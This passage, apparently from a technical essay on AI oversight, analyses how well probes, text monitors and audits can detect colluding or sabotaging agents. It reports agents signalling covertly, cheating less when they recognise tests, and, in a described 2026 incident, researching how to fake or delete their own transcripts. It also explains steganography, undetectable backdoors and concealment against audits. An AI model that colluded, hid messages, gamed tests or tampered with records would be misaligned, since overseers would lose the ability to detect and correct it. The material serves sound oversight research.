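Rose and colleagues tested their collusion detectors, which are probes that read a model's internal activity, on a benchmark called NARCBench. They trained the probes on committees of four agents. In some committees, two members had secret instructions to push for a particular option. The researchers then tested the probes on other tasks without retraining them.

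In one of these tasks, four agents played blackjack. One colluder counted cards and used casual table talk to signal to a partner when to bet more. Each pair invented its own code. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant the remaining cards were unfavorable. The table shows how well language models detected the collusion from the conversation.

| Monitor | Collusive games flagged, out of 20 | Honest games flagged, out of 20 |
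|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no hints | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no hints | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with examples from the committees | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with examples of blackjack signals | 20 | 0 |

Without hints, the monitors could barely tell colluding games from honest ones, if at all. When given the committee examples, which came from the same task as the probes' training data, Claude caught 11 of the 20 colluding games. It flagged none of the 20 honest games, but with so few games, its false-positive rate could be as high as 14%. A flag could therefore be as little as 4 times as likely in a colluding game as in an honest one.

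The collusion was easier to see in the bets. The correlation between the partner's bets and the card count averaged 0.42, about four standard errors above zero, while the honest players' average was close to zero. Each game had eight hands, so the correlation in a single game had to be roughly 0.65 to be significant, and 10 of the 20 games reached that. An overseer can run this test without decoding the conversation, but has to know that the card count matters.

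For each of the four models tested, the best probe-based detector had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack games. But the best detector differed between models, and choosing it after seeing the results overstates the performance an overseer should expect. For GPT-OSS-20B, the five detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.99.

Detection was harder on a set of tasks that included sabotaged code reviews and slanted news stories. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best detector caught 38% of collusion at a 1% false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is uncertain because the set had only 36 honest runs. Even if none of those runs triggered a false alarm, the true rate could be 8%.

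Collusion that nobody requested was even harder to detect. In a task from other researchers, two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough information to check it. At least one agent approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. The agents' explanations or later reflections contained reasoning about the collusion in only two of those rounds. Three of the five detectors did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may have shown poor judgment rather than colluded.

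In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) examined episodes from the same source and found that agents discussed the collusion openly in their messages to each other. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.89, while Mohsin and Rahman's probe was at chance. Their finding may be compatible with that of Rose and colleagues, who looked for admissions in the explanations and reflections. An overseer should therefore search all of the agents' messages before concluding that the agents left no written evidence.

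### What a collusion detector responds to

In NARCBench, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the instructions, whether or not the agents followed them. Mohsin and Rahman used 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews to test for this and two other problems. The groups had three to eight members, and the number of colluders ranged from one to all but one of the members.

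To check whether detectors were picking up the decision to collude or just the instructions to do so, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions but refused. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. If an overseer already knows that an agent was told to collude, a flag from this second detector has a likelihood ratio of only 1.04 for whether the agent did so.

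Training a new probe with refusers among the negative examples seemed to fix the problem, raising the AUROC to 1.00. But the refusers' prompts also contained a note that they had declined, which the probe could detect. When the researchers removed the instructions, the note and the private messages from the text the model was processing, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Part of that drop may have occurred because the probe was never trained on colluders without instructions.

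The timing of a test can also inflate its results. NARCBench's committee test scores a discussion after the vote and counts collusion only if the colluders voted for their chosen option. A rule that flags any vote for that option had an AUROC of 0.990 on this test, but it detects nothing before the vote. Language models that read the discussion had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore recommend scoring every attempt, successful or not, before the outcome is known.

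Comparisons between probes and monitors that read text can also be misleading. In 57% of collusion attempts on the committees, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. A classifier that used every member's stated position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. The new probe caught 86%, but largely because it could detect the secret instructions, which weren't in the public discussion. Most attempts with no public argument failed, and such attempts made up only 19% of the successful ones.

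A detector that recognises secret instructions can still be useful, for example if an attacker has inserted them into an agent's prompt. But if collusion is rare, most of its flags will be false alarms. Its false-alarm rate may also change between tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the probe from committees to code reviews, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate produced 2.5%, and moving the probe from code reviews to committees produced 4%. An overseer should reset the threshold using honest episodes of the new task.

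To look for signs of the decision to collude, the researchers gave agents identical instructions and let each one choose whether to join. A probe trained to separate agents that joined from those that refused had an AUROC of 0.73 on these two groups after the instructions were gone, which suggests that the models' internal activity contains some information about the decision. But as a monitor, even the best version of the probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. More examples of agents that joined hardly helped. In one version, increasing the number of examples from 160 to 674 raised the share of attempts caught only from 10% to 14%.

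## Where more data does not help

Quadrupling the number of examples barely improved Mohsin and Rahman's collusion probe. In some cases even unlimited data would not improve a test, because an honest agent and a dishonest one would leave the same evidence.

The total variation distance between two hypotheses is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any set of observations. The observations that trigger an alarm are one such set. If honest agents trigger it 5% of the time, saboteurs can therefore trigger it at most 5% of the time plus this distance:

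power ≤ significance level + total variation distance

Under the invented probabilities for the twelve-line change to the log script, 5% of honest changes and 38% of sabotaged ones have a flaw that the reviewer finds but the tests miss. No set of findings has a larger gap than these 33 points. A test that examines one change and has a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore have at most 38% power, which it reaches by raising the alarm whenever the reviewer finds such a flaw.

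More transcripts usually increase the distance, and Pinsker's inequality limits how quickly. If each of n independent transcripts has a KL divergence of D, the distance between the two hypotheses' predictions for the whole sample is at most √(nD/2). For 80% power at a 5% significance level, the distance must be at least 0.75, so

n ≥ 2 × 0.75² / D ≈ 1.1/D

The inequality holds for the KL divergence in either direction, so the smaller value gives the stricter requirement. For an agent that sabotages every change, the smaller value is 0.31, so the overseer needs at least four changes. A simple decision rule needs seven changes and raises the alarm when at least two of them contain a flaw that the tests miss. Honest agents trigger this alarm 4.4% of the time and saboteurs 81%.

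With the human auditors' flags and an agent that sabotages 1% of its episodes, D is 0.0000093, which gives a bound of about 120,000 transcripts. An actual test needs about 330,000, so an overseer can use the bound to reject a plan as too small but not to confirm that it is large enough.

When both hypotheses predict the same observations, D is zero and power stays at 5% however many transcripts the overseer has. A better monitor doesn't help, because it can only rescore transcripts that look the same under both hypotheses. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, prove a similar limit for auditors who choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. They study whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, and they note that the limit applies only to tests of the model's behavior, so it doesn't apply to someone who can search the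 training data.

Suppose a saboteur and an honest agent take actions that look identical. An overseer who sees only the actions cannot tell the agents apart, however many transcripts they read. Now suppose the overseer can also read each agent's written reasoning, which reveals the saboteur's purpose in 10% of episodes and wrongly suggests sabotage by the honest agent in 0.1%. In 16 transcripts, the chance of finding at least one such passage is 81% for the saboteur and 1.6% for the honest agent.

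### Outputs that are indistinguishable by design

Cryptographers have proved that some hidden behavior is undetectable under stated assumptions. One example is steganography, which hides a message inside innocent-looking content. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn showed that no efficient test can distinguish content with a hidden message from ordinary content if four conditions hold:

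- The sender and receiver share a secret key.
- The sender can draw samples of what would ordinarily come next.
- Ordinary content is random enough to leave room for a message.
- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger result in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*. If the sender knows the exact probabilities of ordinary content, and encryption has already made the hidden message look random, content carrying the message can have the same distribution as ordinary content. The KL divergence is then zero, and an overseer reading the content couldn't tell the two apart even with unlimited computing power. Language models can provide the exact probabilities the sender needs.

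The mathematics is sound, but two agents would struggle to meet its conditions. They would need to agree on a secret without their overseer noticing. A language model also doesn't normally control the random draw that selects its tokens, so it would probably need separate software to write its messages. The colluding blackjack players in Rose and colleagues' experiment improvised their codes instead, and both text monitors and probes on the models' internal activity could detect them.

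A perfectly hidden message can still have visible effects. If an agent that writes a code change secretly tells the agent reviewing it when to skip a check, an overseer can compare the two agents' actions and find lapses that coincide, without decoding any messages. To avoid detection, the agents would have to coordinate only rarely or in ways that the overseer doesn't measure.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues, describes how a malicious trainer can make a classifier misbehave on inputs with a secret trigger. According to one theorem, if nobody can forge a certain kind of digital signature, an auditor who can only submit inputs can't feasibly find even one on which the model differs from an honest version. According to another, even an auditor who can inspect the model and its training data can't feasibly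 detect the backdoor. This second theorem applies to particular simple kinds of model and assumes that a certain problem of learning from noisy data is hard.

The honest and backdoored models behave differently on some inputs, but an auditor with limited computing power can't find those inputs, much as with the hash-protected trigger that Wu and Hilton describe. If the chance of hitting a trigger is one in 10³⁰ per query, a billion random queries have about a one in 10²¹ chance of finding it. An overseer who records what happens in deployment may still see the misbehavior when someone uses the trigger. The theorems concern backdoors that a person plants deliberately, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces backdoors.

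### A baseline known only roughly

A much more common limit is uncertainty about how often the monitor flags honest agents. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of sabotage and has a false-positive rate of 5%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. An innocent agent might then be flagged in 5.2% of episodes. If the false-positive rate is really 5.0%, an agent that sabotages 0.27% of episodes would be flagged just as often. The overseer therefore can't attribute the extra flags to sabotage, even with a billion transcripts. If the false-positive rate is really 4.8%, sabotage in up to 0.53% of episodes could go unnoticed.

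Part of this uncertainty comes from having too few innocent transcripts. If an overseer compares n suspect transcripts with m₀ innocent ones, the comparison is about as precise as one with a perfectly known baseline and

1 / (1/n + 1/m₀)

suspect transcripts. This number is always smaller than m₀, however large n becomes. The table applies the formula to the earlier case of averaging suspicion scores, where bad transcripts score one standard deviation higher than innocent ones and make up 1% of the total.

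| Innocent transcripts for the baseline | Suspect transcripts needed |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | no number is enough |
| 80,000 | about 270,000 |
| 100,000 | about 160,000 |
| 1 million | about 66,000 |
| Baseline known exactly | about 62,000 |

Shihab and colleagues faced this limit when they tried to detect that a model had seen 20% of a set of items during training. They had 250 clean items for comparison and tested five methods of scoring the model's responses. The best method needed 96 suspect items for 80% power at a 5% significance level, and another needed 837. Two others couldn't reach 80% power with any number of suspect items, because even with a perfectly known baseline they would have needed about 258 and 573, both more than the number of clean items.

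Even the figure of 96 was too low. On items the researchers had set aside for the audit, the same score was worse at separating seen from unseen items, so the number required rose to about 1,280.

The usual sample-size formula also performed badly when it recommended small samples. In all nine sets of items that passed the researchers' check for mismatched text, samples that should have given 80% power gave between 1% and 74%. Simulating the planned test on the calibration data worked better. For eight of the nine sets, the simulation recommended a sample size that gave between 79% and 92% power, and for the other it correctly indicated that the score was unreliable.

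A larger baseline doesn't help if its transcripts differ from the suspect ones for reasons unrelated to misbehavior. In six of Shihab and colleagues' comparisons, the items the model had seen came from different collections than the items it hadn't. A classifier that read only the text separated them with an AUROC of about 0.95. An auditor who treated such a difference as evidence of leaked questions would become more confident in that mistake as the sample grew. An overseer who uses an older, trusted agent as the baseline for a new one risks the same error.

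The overseer can remove much of this uncertainty by having people review the flags and dismiss the false alarms. Running both agents on the same tasks removes differences caused by the tasks, but not differences in the agents' honest habits.

### One chance to act

An agent may have only one opportunity to commit a harmful act, such as deleting a company's backups. The overseer then has one transcript in which to recognise sabotage, so the bound for one transcript applies. If the evidence were as weak as in the log-script table, power would be at most 38% at a 5% significance level, and at most 1% if the overseer accepted only a 0.1% risk of wrongly blocking the agent's work.

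Records of the agent's other work help only if a dishonest agent would also behave differently there. If it would work honestly until it had access to the backups, 100,000 clean transcripts of routine coding are just as probable from this agent as from one that will never cause harm, so their likelihood ratio is 1. This differs from the evidential ceiling that Kaur calculates for rare behavior, because running more of the same tests would not help here at all.

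A thousand companies might each give a copy of the agent one such opportunity. Together, they would have a series of episodes and could use the methods for estimating rates. But if the sabotage rate is one in 1,000, they would get their first direct evidence of it only when someone lost their backups.

The overseer can run the agent repeatedly in advance in an isolated copy of the company's systems. If 299 independent runs are clean, they rule out a sabotage rate of 1% only in that environment. Varying the details of the situation makes the result apply more widely. After an incident, reruns can also test innocent explanations, as they did when Kimi K2 Thinking copied validation answers.

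### Models that recognise tests

A rerun is useful only if the agent behaves as it would in deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish tests from deployment. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which leading models made this distinction with an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in them, but otherwise misbehaves at its deployment rate p. Its misbehavior rate in testing is (1 − r)p. If r is 90%, ruling out a deployment rate of 1% takes about 3,000 clean tests instead of 299. If r is 100%, no number of clean tests is enough. The developer can't learn r from the clean results, because a model that recognises every test and one that never misbehaves would both pass.

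*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it thought it was being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge then rated how strongly awareness of being tested was connected to what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found a connection to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

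The 9% and 43% come from different models and measure different things, so they don't show how fast awareness is growing. As cheema points out, Anthropic also says little about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a developer can't correct a measured misbehavior rate for awareness.

A controlled rerun can measure the effect directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

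| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Runs per condition to detect this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | about 1,900 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | about 25 |

The last column uses the earlier formula for comparing two rates, with 80% power at a one-sided 5% level. Fable 5.2's change is large enough for a small experiment to detect, while Fable 5.1's could easily be due to chance. The results cover one obviously artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have realised that some of the tasks without the line were tests, so its cheating rate when it believes a task is real could be above 34%. If a developer ran only tests with the line, more data would make the 7% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to that rate.

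Models' awareness of being tested has already affected decisions about them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. *The Evaluation Differential* discusses a training method that reduced covert misbehavior in tests but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. The paper recommends limiting safety claims to the conditions that a developer has tested.

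Researchers can also try to change what a model believes about its situation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which altering a model's internal activity made it behave more as it would in deployment. A developer can then compare the model's behavior with and without the intervention. But the paper also cites a warning that probes for test awareness may respond to a prompt's format, so the developer should confirm that the intervention changes the intended belief.

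Studying real use avoids the artificial setting. Transluce measured misbehavior in past coding sessions, where the agents were doing work that people wanted. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took a similar approach and forecast misbehavior using a simulation based on its employees' use of its coding tool (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Neither method can cover situations that have not yet arisen, such as an agent's first access to a company's backups.

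A developer may also be able to benefit from an agent's uncertainty about whether it is being tested. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models an AI system that can't tell whether a task is real or remember earlier tests. Testing then exposes some misaligned systems and gives others a reason to behave well in deployment, because they might still be in a test. If 99 of 100 opportunities for sabotage are tests, in random order, and the agent takes the first one, the chance that it is real is only 1%. Adding tests helps in this model, but the advantage disappears if the agent learns to recognise the real task.

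### Records that an agent can change

The calculations so far assume that the transcript is accurate. If an agent can replace its transcript with one from an honest episode, the total variation distance is zero, and the overseer's power falls back to 5%.

Missing records also limit what a large sample can show. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 episodes, 1% of the transcripts are missing, and the other 9,900 are clean. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of misbehavior. But the agent might have deleted exactly the transcripts that showed misbehavior, in which case the rate is 1%. With a million episodes and 1% missing, the overseer still couldn't rule out a rate of 1%.

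A missing transcript can be evidence of sabotage. If technical faults lose one honest transcript in 1,000, and a saboteur deletes half of its incriminating ones, a missing transcript has a likelihood ratio of 500 in favor of sabotage. Reviewers can notice that a transcript is missing only if a separate system records that the episode took place.

METR found that agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face extensively researched how to edit, delete or fake their own transcripts. The agents wrongly expected the benchmark's scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. Some built working prototypes for making the record show actions they had not taken.

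So far, agents have mostly failed to hide their misbehavior. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in written reasoning, logs and other records. Rein still recommends treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and protecting the systems that record and display them as carefully as any other critical security system.

The most direct solution is to keep the records where the agent can't alter them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on 20 small coding tasks inside an isolated environment, while a system outside it recorded every action. About a third of the agents that cheated considered in their reasoning whether they would be caught, but none could tamper with the logs. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents tried to modify local logs, but those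 were not the authoritative record. Protected logs preserve evidence of what an agent did, but the overseer may still be unable to tell from them whether it acted on purpose.

### When more auditing produces fewer catches

An agent that expects an audit may try harder to hide. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model an agent that chooses between authorised work and a violation, and chooses how much effort to spend on concealment. The developer chooses how often to audit and how heavily to penalise detected violations.

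Suppose a violation is worth 10 points to the agent, an audit finds a concealed violation half the time, and the penalty is 2,000 points. The developer can remove the incentive by auditing a little more than

10 / (0.5 × 2,000) = 1%

of episodes. A larger penalty would make even rarer audits sufficient. But if the agent can lose only the 10 points it gained, the formula gives 200%, and even auditing every episode isn't enough.

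If a violation earns the agent 10 points and it loses 3 by destroying all the evidence, it still gains 7 points with no risk of a penalty, so no number of audits and no penalty can deter it. The developer has to protect the evidence, make the agent lose more than 10 points by concealing the violation, or make the violation less attractive.

More frequent audits deter some agents, but those that still misbehave hide their actions more carefully. Gans and Holden prove that the chance of catching such an agent can therefore fall. For example, if a developer doubles the audit rate from 10% to 20%, but better concealment cuts the share of violations that an audit finds from 80% to 30%, the chance of catching a violation drops from 8% to 6%. The developer would read twice as many transcripts, find fewer cases, and might wrongly conclude that the agent has improved. Correcting the result with the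 old true-positive rate of 80% would still underestimate the number of violations.

Random audits also lose their effect if the agent can find out in advance which episodes the developer will audit. In the model, the developer then has to audit a minimum share of episodes, and increasing the penalty doesn't lower it. Rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable, because the agent gains the most by learning when they will happen.

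Gans and Holden apply this to the July incident. They attribute the failure to the incentives, because the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. On their message board, the agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Giving up earned nothing, and disqualification could take away no more than the credit for the task, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse for an agent than stopping. The scorer was also fixed in advance, which made it worth the agents' effort to investigate. Giving agents some credit for stopping would reduce the gain from cheating.

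The model assumes that agents understand the audits and weigh penalties against gains. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty in a training objective may not change which action a real agent prefers. A developer would have to test whether it does by varying the penalty and measuring the agent's behavior with records the agent can't alter.
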